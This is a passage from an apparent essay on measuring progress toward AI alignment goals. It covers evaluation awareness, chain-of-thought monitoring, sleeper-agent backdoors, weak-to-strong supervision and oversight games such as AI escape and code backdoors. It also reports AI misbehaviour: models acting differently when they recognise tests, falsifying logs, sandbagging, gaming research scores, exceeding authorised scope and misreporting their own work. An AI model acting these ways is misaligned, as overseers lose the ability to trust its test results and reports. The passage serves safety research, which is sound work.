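A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since random scores would have a low correlation too. Their figures come from models that are now old, but the check takes little work, and a developer that adopts a benchmark as its standard of success can repeat it on current models.

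### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can undermine all these methods, because they assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on models whose written reasoning they could read. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), an OpenAI research post, reports that during one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI was training the model to be more capable at that stage, and the training tasks included no alignment tests.

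In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment suggesting that these remarks affect the model's behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Hobbhahn cautions that the effect was only partial and has several possible explanations, but he concludes that evaluations now provide a much weaker signal. For example, if a model mentions the test in 20% of runs, researchers don't know how far to trust the results from the other 80%.

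Counting such remarks can miss cases in which a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, therefore asked 12 models directly whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Of the 746 transcripts used, 413 came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial developers' model families, the newest model did best.

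Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The measurement also depends on details unrelated to awareness. Real conversations looked more or less test-like depending on which company's model had taken part in them, and the questions that worked best for one model could be nearly useless for another.

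*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Published figures are hard to compare because, as the paper also notes, developers' reports on the subject use different metrics. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hobbhahn recalls such remarks in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, while Li and colleagues cite an Apollo figure of up to a third of the runs in which the model schemed.

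Many clean runs can be weak evidence if the agent recognises most of the tests. Suppose an agent commits violations in 1 of 1,000 real tasks, ten times the limit, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, it would almost certainly fail within 30,000 runs. If it recognises 95% of them, only 1,500 runs are informative, and it has a 22% chance of passing. If it recognises 99%, the chance is 74%.

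The developer can avoid part of this problem by having reviewers check a random sample of customers' real tasks, as the authorised-scope goal specifies. The agent then has no artificial test to recognise, but any violations the reviewers find have already happened to a customer. The agent might also behave well only where it expects someone to check its work. OpenAI also found reasoning about grading or oversight in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, though in only about 0.03% of the model's turns.

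### When better results have two explanations

Developers can train a model to behave better in alignment tests, but it may be unclear what the model has learned. One of OpenAI's tests strongly pressures an agent to falsify a log after it has recorded values above a permitted threshold. OpenAI compared a version of o3 from late in its capability training with the version it released. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of runs in which the model wrote about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%.

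The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons, which would be a success. But it may instead have learned to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account, and OpenAI says it is working on ways to tell the two apart. Until it can, a developer can claim to have met the goal "the model doesn't falsify logs in this test", but can't yet say whether it has met the goal of making an honest model.

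Results on other tests were less favourable. On a test of whether a model deliberately underperforms when a good score would have unwelcome consequences, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. This increase makes it unlikely that the training simply taught the model to pass every alignment test.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

Reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is one of the main ways to tell these explanations apart, but it has become less dependable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" from previous models in chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

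In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It found this largely in tests that instructed the model to evade them, which is different from a model doing so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Astra may be both better aligned than its predecessor and harder to check. But OpenAI's evidence for the improvement comes from tests of behaviour, and chain-of-thought monitoring would have been a way to check whether the good behaviour had the right cause. An organisation that plans to judge success in 2028 by reading its agents' reasoning is therefore also relying on that reasoning still being readable then. It can reduce the risk by making readable reasoning a separate goal and by deciding now what it would do if the reasoning became unreadable.

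### A test that found a failure

Tests of current models can also work. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing it internally. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the company did not name. It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own work accurately.

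This is close to the authorised-scope goal, and the developer found the problem before customers did. The result is also easier to interpret than a pass would have been, because imperfect tests are often much better at showing that a goal has not been met than at showing that it has. Suppose the auditors in the earlier example wrongly fail 10% of good agents. They would fail 3 good agents and 42 violators, so a failed audit would lower the probability that an agent meets the goal from 0.3 to about 0.07. A pass would raise it only to 0.49.

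Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at not giving up on unfinished tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance this persistence with staying within scope. Reviewers who measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. Because the model did not always describe its actions accurately, reviewers would have to check records it can't write, such as server logs.

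### Which research results people can check

Some alignment goals are research results, and some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research. People would then have to judge whether the work is any good. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes two ways to do this. People can examine the output, for example by reading a string theory textbook and checking its claims. They can also examine the process that produced it, for example by considering the authors' reputation and the peer review.

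Most judgments of a claim or a piece of work depend on both its content and what we know about its source. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, colleagues can usually assume that a human researcher is trying to do good work, but they may have less reason to assume this of an AI.

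How well people can check the output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds:

- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a clear metric has improved, such as the rate at which a model cheats on coding tasks.
- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data and predicts new results. He includes mathematics here because its methods of checking are strong.
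- In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is an example, as is a theory about AI systems that nobody can test yet.

People have generally judged normal science well, but they have been much less reliable with conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, and he suggests using that automated research to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. For instance, researchers could hide recent results in string theory from an AI, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the right answers. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find them.

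These experiments supply the known answers that a test needs, but they can mislead. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two datasets used to study the supervision of advanced AI had correlations of 78% and 89% with capability. If people get better answers with a newer AI, that may be because the AI knows more rather than because they have become better at catching its mistakes. The experiments therefore need some trials in which the AI argues for a wrong answer.

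Success is harder to recognise if an AI might be scheming, meaning that it pursues power while hiding its aims from its overseers. A manager who checks an employee's code for honest mistakes can be less thorough than one who suspects sabotage, and Carlsmith notes that science's good record mostly comes from settings without saboteurs. A scheming AI could also withhold good research, and reviewers can't detect this by reading what it submits.

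An organisation considering a research goal can ask what kind of checking the result would need. If the goal is "Find a training method that halves violations on tasks we have kept secret", outsiders could confirm success within weeks. "Develop a correct theory of how AI agents form goals" might be more valuable, but the organisation could reach its deadline with a theory that half the experts reject. Experimental programmes have some of the same problem. Carlsmith acknowledges that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the experimental results into a judgment about risk.

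### The bumpers plan and what would refute it

Bowman's plan in *Putting up Bumpers* relies on tests more openly than most. He doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work. He proposes instead to put up bumpers, like the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it in several ways. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the model appears well aligned, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

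The plan is for early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. According to Bowman, its key hypothesis is that if such a system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment before the harm occurs. He doesn't trust any single technique to do this, but expects about half a dozen together to be enough.

Passing several audits together is much stronger evidence of alignment when the audits' mistakes are unrelated. If six methods each catch 60% of misaligned models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.4% of misaligned models get past all six, and passing them all would raise a 30% chance of alignment to 99%. If all six miss the same models, passing them would raise it only to 52%. Readable reasoning makes several of Bowman's methods more effective, so a fall in monitorability like the one OpenAI reported for Astra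 could weaken them at the same time.

Repeating the cycle is also risky, because each time developers change the training in response to a warning, they may be selecting for a model that avoids the warning instead of one that is aligned. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent and varied methods might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but that a handful of attempts could be too many with only two or three methods. A developer could guard against this by keeping one method out of the cycle and using it only on the final model.

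As worded, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because after almost any accident someone can describe a test that would have caught the problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI designed a test on which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI could presumably have built a similar test earlier. So the incident is compatible with the hypothesis that a known technique could reveal such behaviour, even though the test came too late to prevent the break-in.

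A developer that wants to rely on the hypothesis should therefore commit to a version that could be false. It might predict that a particular team, using a fixed set of methods, will catch at least 90% of seriously misaligned models within four weeks. Bowman suggests a suitable challenge, in which researchers who know every method try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them. Suppose they build 20 misaligned models. If the team really catches 90%, it would miss five or more only about 4% of the time, so five misses would be good grounds for rejecting the prediction. A real model that passed the full audit and was later found to have been dangerously misaligned all along would also be good grounds for rejecting it.

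The developer and the challengers would have to agree beforehand on which models count as realistic. Otherwise, the developer could dismiss every model that got past the auditors as one that would never arise in ordinary training. If the auditors catch all 20 models, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 14% of models like these. If a model with a 30% chance of being aligned then passed the audit, that chance would rise to at least 75%, provided that real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones. Bowman expects real flaws to be harder to find in systems that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

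## Gathering evidence when no existing system can meet the goal

A developer that adopts the authorised-scope goal in 2026 can't test the agent it hopes to have in 2028. It can only run proxy tests, on today's agents or on easier tasks, and judge what the results imply about the later agent. To make that judgment, it always has to assume that the proxy resembles the real case in the ways that matter.

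*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why this assumption is harder to check in alignment than in most research. An engineer who wants a more capable model can train one, measure it and try again. But nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments corrected them. Developers who were equally mistaken about a powerful AI might find out only after releasing it.

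### Non-experts supervising a model that knows more

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than any expert. "Sandwiching" experiments simulate this with non-experts who know less than a current model. The non-experts use a technique to try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts. Experts then judge how well they did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tried this on two hard question-answering tasks. The non-experts simply talked with the model to draw out its knowledge, which worked imperfectly but better than the researchers expected. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software, with an AI building a program that a user describes in ordinary language. The researchers want non-expert supervision to produce results close to those of expert supervision.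 They avoid judging finished programs, partly because a coding bug can look like a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

To apply such results to the future, we have to assume that experts facing a superhuman AI will be in much the same position as non-experts facing today's models. This assumption may be wrong, because a future AI could make kinds of mistakes that no human has learned to recognise. Such an AI might also try to mislead its supervisors, unlike a cooperative model in an experiment.

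For the authorised-scope goal, the assumption is fairly safe. The developer could ask office staff to find violations in an agent's records, then have security specialists look for any they missed. The reviewers in 2028 will have a similar job, though the records may be longer.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can also replace the human supervisor with a weak model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from OpenAI's Superalignment effort, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then trained a much larger model, the "student", on those labels. The student would repeat the mistakes if it just copied its supervisor, but it could do better if the labels drew out what it already knew.

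They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is how well the large model does when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed 12 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.4.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
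| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The worst results came from modeling people's preferences, which is the task closest to real alignment work because developers use such models to train their assistants. In chess, the PGR also fell as the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same size, which is discouraging if AI systems keep improving and people don't.

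Changes to the training method improved results on some tasks. When Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped in chess but not in predicting preferences.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than their student models imitated a small model's mistakes. The student models' training data also included a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text will exist for tasks that only a superhuman AI can do.

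Later work has refined the method. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that some weak labels do harm, and got better results by letting the student use its own answers to questions it could already answer correctly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) examines what happens when the data change, as they will between today's tasks and those of 2028. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proposes that a successful method should converge on the right answers as data grows. Plain training on weak labels fails this test, because with unlimited data the student would be expected to copy its supervisor perfectly, including its errors.

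In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' success carried over only partly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, results improved by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. That method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so this didn't test the 0.97 result. The researchers suspect they applied the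 method badly.

Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. One ignored the weak supervisor and gave the most common answer to each maths question, because that answer was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. If they had missed this one, a method that used no supervision would have received a high score for supervision.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

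A single experiment measures oversight at one gap in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how the success of oversight changes as the gap widens. In it, language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight.

They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is H and the Guard's is G, the Guard should win with probability

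1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points lower therefore wins 1 game in 11. Each model also had a general rating from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability, then used them to estimate success when the strongest Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
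|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others partly because the games have different chance baselines. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in Debate, while a random player would almost never win the other games.

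These are estimates for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, but did not run the whole chain. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed only 73% of the time.

The direction of the lines may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters gained little, so oversight should become easier if both sides improve together. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than reviewers, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote working backdoors rather than because they hid them better. Even the strongest attackers did not clearly exceed 50% success against the weakest reviewers, so the 10% estimate for reviewers appears to be well outside the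 range the researchers observed.

Carrying these results over also assumes that a model told to play a villain resembles one with harmful aims of its own, and that the lines stay straight for more capable models. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified. A developer can still borrow the method. If it uses an AI monitor to look for scope violations, it can test several generations of monitors against several generations of agents to see which side is improving faster.

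They also show why a small risk matters if developers take it repeatedly. If each new generation brings a 5% chance of permanently losing control, and a new one arrives every six months, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 13.5 generations, or a little under seven years.

### Testing remedies on models with planted flaws

Researchers can use planted flaws to test remedies as well as audits. They call a model with such a flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

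In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour once a model has it, but not that ordinary training produces it.

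A successful remedy is harder to interpret than a failed one, because a planted flaw may be easier to remove than a natural one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone always has to judge how relevant a model organism is to the real system, and that a mistake in this judgment can invalidate a whole safety assessment.

A developer could train one agent to exceed its authority whenever this helps it finish a task, then apply the developer's remedy to that agent. If the violations continued, the developer would have learned with little effort that the remedy can fail. If they stopped, the developer should repeat the test on agents that other teams had trained by different methods before putting much confidence in the result.

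### Ten failures and the automated researchers

Current models also have flaws that nobody planted. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten of them, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, power seeking, and sycophancy (caving in to a user's false beliefs).

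For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on only one test. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. A method that scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.27 but a geometric mean of 0. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics,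 general knowledge or following instructions.

The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the failure in conversations with an automated auditor called Petri. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

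Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

But the contest was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. The result is stronger evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply than that their ideas are better.

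In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 in April. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Opus 4.8 is also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, so the trial provides little evidence about supervising a far more capable model.

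The paper's main caveat is that its results may not extend to problems that nobody can measure well. If a failure is new or rare, the agents may have no benchmark to improve on. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that chance would raise its score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

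The study is fairly encouraging for the authorised-scope goal, because reviewers can define and count violations. It is weaker evidence about a goal such as "the model has no hidden aims". Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research on goals like this, where human approval is a poor guide to whether the work is correct. Agents that learn from that approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

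More studies don't necessarily solve this problem, because studies that rest on the same assumption can all be wrong together, just as several audits can miss the same models.

### Extending a trend to 2028

A developer with several generations of agents can use their results to forecast those of the next generations. The developer needs to fit a trend, state the range of conditions tested, and name what could break the trend. The figures in the following example are invented.

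| Agent | Release | Violations in 10,000 test tasks | Estimated share of tests that the agent recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | October 2024 | 160 | 1% |
| B | October 2025 | 50 | 5% |
| C | October 2026 | 10 | 60% |

The number of violations fell by a factor of 3.2 and then by a factor of 5. If we fit a straight line to the logarithms of the three numbers, violations fall fourfold with each generation:

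violations per 10,000 tasks = 43 / 4^(g − 2)

Here g is 1 for agent A, 2 for B and so on. The formula predicts 2.7 violations for agent D in October 2027 and 0.67 for agent E in October 2028. Agent E's rate would be about 1 in 15,000 tasks, so the developer would meet its goal of 1 in 10,000 two months before its deadline.

Three points are very little evidence for a trend, though. The standard 95% prediction interval for agent E runs from about 1 violation in 4 million tasks to 1 in 55. Calculating how fast progress has to be is more useful. To get from 10 violations to 1 in two generations, the developer must cut them by a factor of about 3.2 each time. The slower of its two improvements so far was just large enough.

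This calculation applies only to the conditions the developer has tested. Suppose the test tasks take a skilled person two hours, while the goal covers tasks of up to eight. If customers' tasks are on average four times as long as the test tasks, and the risk grows in proportion, agent E would commit 2.7 violations in 10,000 tasks and miss the goal. Harder tasks could raise the rate further. Bowkis and colleagues note that cheating and false claims of success seem to increase with difficulty. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

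The last column gives another reason for caution, since models may behave better in tests they recognise. If agent C never commits violations when it recognises a test, all 10 of its violations occurred in the 40% of tests it did not recognise, a rate of 25 in 10,000. The same correction gives 162 in 10,000 for agent A and 53 for agent B. The latest improvement then shrinks from a factor of 5 to about 2, and the developer would still need two fivefold improvements to reach its goal.

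New abilities can break a trend too. Agents A and B may have stayed out of the payroll system only because they couldn't get past its access controls. If agent D can get past them, we can't predict what it will do from the earlier agents' good behaviour. A new training method could also raise or lower the rate.

A trend is least useful for a first attempt at something dangerous. If a bank gives an agent control over all its payments and one violation could empty its accounts, the bank can't make 30,000 attempts to measure how often violations happen. It could instead start with small sums and raise the limit gradually, so that each step is close to the last. This works only if the bank can recover from failures at each step and serious failures aren't confined to the higher limits.

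The developer can check its trend by publishing a forecast for agent D before testing that agent. If the formula is right, agent D would commit seven or more violations in 10,000 tasks only about 2% of the time. Seeing that many would be a good reason to abandon the forecast for agent E, and the developer would find out a year before the deadline.

### Arvan's argument that tests can't tell

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks no amount of testing can solve the problem. His 2025 opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell people the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both rules produce the same behaviour before that date, so no earlier test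 could show which one the model had learned. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one.

Arvan adds that a model can encounter endlessly many situations, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them. In particular, no model has had real power over humanity, so nobody has observed what one would do with it. He concludes that reliable alignment is impossible, and that society should control AI as it controls people, through policing, military force and social incentives.

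However, all reasoning from experience has this gap. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule "emeralds are green until 2030 and blue afterwards". A treasurer who has been honest for twenty years might be waiting for a larger sum to steal. We still make reasonable predictions about both, so a rival rule that fits the data can't by itself make prediction impossible. Arvan's own solution also needs such predictions, because anyone relying on deterrence has to infer from past behaviour that an AI will respond to it.

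This reply refutes the claim of impossibility, but a serious worry remains. We have no reason to think that emeralds will change colour, whereas an AI with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well until it had power. Developers also reward good behaviour where they can observe it, which doesn't distinguish a safe model from one that is waiting for power.

Tests that a safe model and a waiting model would both pass therefore can't reduce the probability that a model is waiting. If a developer puts that probability at 10%, it should still be 10% after a million such tests. To lower it, the developer needs evidence that is more likely if the model is safe than if it is waiting.

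A model's training history can provide some evidence about whether it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. A developer can check whether any stage of training rewarded this behaviour and whether earlier versions of the model showed it. The developer can also train models in several ways and see which methods produce it. If none do, including methods designed to encourage it, the worry that the model behaves this way becomes less plausible.

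Evidence about internal mechanisms could add more. Anthropic researchers later found that simple classifiers applied to the sleeper-agent models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when the planted behaviour was about to appear, although they cautioned that natural flaws might look different. Suppose a similar method flags 90% of models that are waiting and 5% of safe ones. If it doesn't flag the developer's model, the probability that the model is waiting falls from 10% to about 1%. But the 90% rate would have to be measured on models with planted flaws. If the method flags only 30% of models with natural ones, the probability falls only to about 7.6%.

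Arvan is right that good behaviour alone is not enough evidence, but developers can also examine a model's internal mechanisms. Their methods for doing so are still too immature to justify great confidence, particularly for a system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it.

### Which evidence should count most

Evidence that a goal is achievable is stronger when it depends on fewer untested assumptions and when the result could realistically have been different. For the authorised-scope goal, a rough ranking from weak to strong is as follows.

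| Evidence | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|
| A better score on the benchmark used to develop the method | The method may exploit features of that benchmark |
| A remedy that works on an agent with a planted flaw | Natural flaws may be harder to remove |
| A remedy that also works on unseen tests and larger models | It has survived some changes of conditions, but not those of 2028 |
| A correct forecast, published in advance, for the next generation | The developer could not fit the trend to a result it had not seen |
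| Several correct forecasts, with separate evidence about training and internal mechanisms | The same mistake is less likely to explain all of it |
| Few violations in the 2028 agent's own early, low-risk use | This observes the right system, but arrives close to the deadline |

The order depends on the goal and the quality of each test. A careful experiment with many planted flaws could be worth more than a forecast so vague that almost any result would fit it.

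Some results should make the developer less confident even if its main score is improving. A method may succeed on small models and then fail on a production model, as in Wen and colleagues' trial. A remedy may help less with each larger model, or an agent may improve faster than the monitor checking it. The model may also commit fewer violations while recognising tests more often, or evidence from its internals may conflict with its good behaviour.

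The developer should decide how much each of these would lower its estimate before it runs the tests. Otherwise, it will be tempted to count successes as evidence for a remedy but dismiss failures as flaws in the experiment. Wen and colleagues may be right that they applied their method badly to Sonnet 4, but until someone applies it well, there is no evidence that it works on production models.

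## What due diligence requires in other fields

Drug companies, armed forces and railway planners also must commit money before they know whether a project will work. Many organisations call the investigation they do beforehand due diligence, a term that comes from American law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, directors and banks that help a company sell shares are liable for false statements in the sale documents unless they can show that they investigated reasonably first.

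Due diligence is an investigation that is proportionate to the stakes, takes place before the decision and leaves a record. A developer that wants to try a training method for two weeks needs very little of it, while one that is about to promise banks reliable agents by 2029 needs much more. The second developer should finish investigating before it makes the promise, because afterwards its staff will have a reason to defend the decision. The record lets outsiders see later what people knew at the time and what they only hoped.

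### Asking what the project is for

In the 1970s, George Heilmeier ran DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He expected anyone who wanted money to answer a short list of questions without jargon:

- What are you trying to do?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
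- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the midterm and final "exams" that will show whether it has worked?

DARPA still uses the list, which suggests that its managers find it helpful. But this is not evidence that the questions lead to better research, since there is no comparison group of similar projects that skipped them.

Alignment researchers could easily overlook current practice. Operators already limit what an agent can do with ordinary access controls, such as a password the agent doesn't have. If these controls alone kept violations to 2 in 10,000 tasks, a new training method would only have to halve the rate to meet the authorised-scope goal, but if the rate were 200 in 10,000, the method would have to reduce it 200-fold.

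### Checking the mechanism before starting

A drug usually acts on a particular molecule in the body, called its target. Before starting a drug programme, researchers try to validate the target by gathering evidence that changing it would change the disease. Genetics can help, because some people are born with variants that make the target more or less active, and researchers can see the effects. For example, mutations that make a protein called PCSK9 more active cause very high cholesterol, and companies later developed two drugs that block it.

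About 10% of drug programmes that reach human trials end in approval. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. If 7% of programmes have such support, this implies success rates of about 23% with it and 9% without it, so even programmes with genetic support would fail about three times in four.

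Nobody assigned genetic support to programmes at random, so the comparison may not show cause. For example, scientists may study a gene more closely after a drug that acts on it succeeds, and researchers discovered most of the genetic support retrospectively. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested for this by checking whether the evidence available in 2013 predicted which programmes advanced over the next five years. Evidence from diseases caused by a single gene still predicted progress, but evidence from large studies of common diseases, where it is often unclear which gene is responsible, did not clearly do so.

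Diseases also differ in how easy they are to treat and how much geneticists know about them. When *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* adjusted for differences between disease areas and for the size of the genetic studies, the odds ratio for success fell from 3.62 to 3.14, so these differences explain only a small part of the effect. Minikel and colleagues also found that genetic support helped most in the later trials, which test whether a drug works, and least in the first trials, which mainly test whether it is safe. We would expect this pattern if genetics identified better targets. The effect is probably partly causal, but a company that starts using genetic evidence to choose targets can't count on a 2.6-fold improvement.

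The evidence for a broader checklist is weaker. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (Cook, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and derived a "5R" framework for checking whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. In 2018, Morgan and colleagues at AstraZeneca reported a large improvement. According to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018), 19% of the company's drug candidates completed the last phase of trials in 2012–2016, compared with 4% in 2005–2010.

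Several other explanations could account for part of this increase:

- AstraZeneca adopted the framework after an unusually bad period, so its results would probably have improved somewhat anyway.
- Success rates across the industry also changed. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found that they fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then began to rise.
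- The company changed many things at once. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, list target validation, dosing models, patient selection and safety assessment among them.
- It may have chosen easier projects. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the data cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug.

A higher success rate also doesn't always mean more drugs. A company that tests 100 candidates and succeeds with 4% gets four drugs. One that tests 20 and succeeds with 19% also gets about four, but spends much less. AstraZeneca did become more selective. It had 287 new discovery programmes in the first period and 76 in the second, according to Senchaudhuri's *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D*, a blog post for a company that sells clinical trial software.

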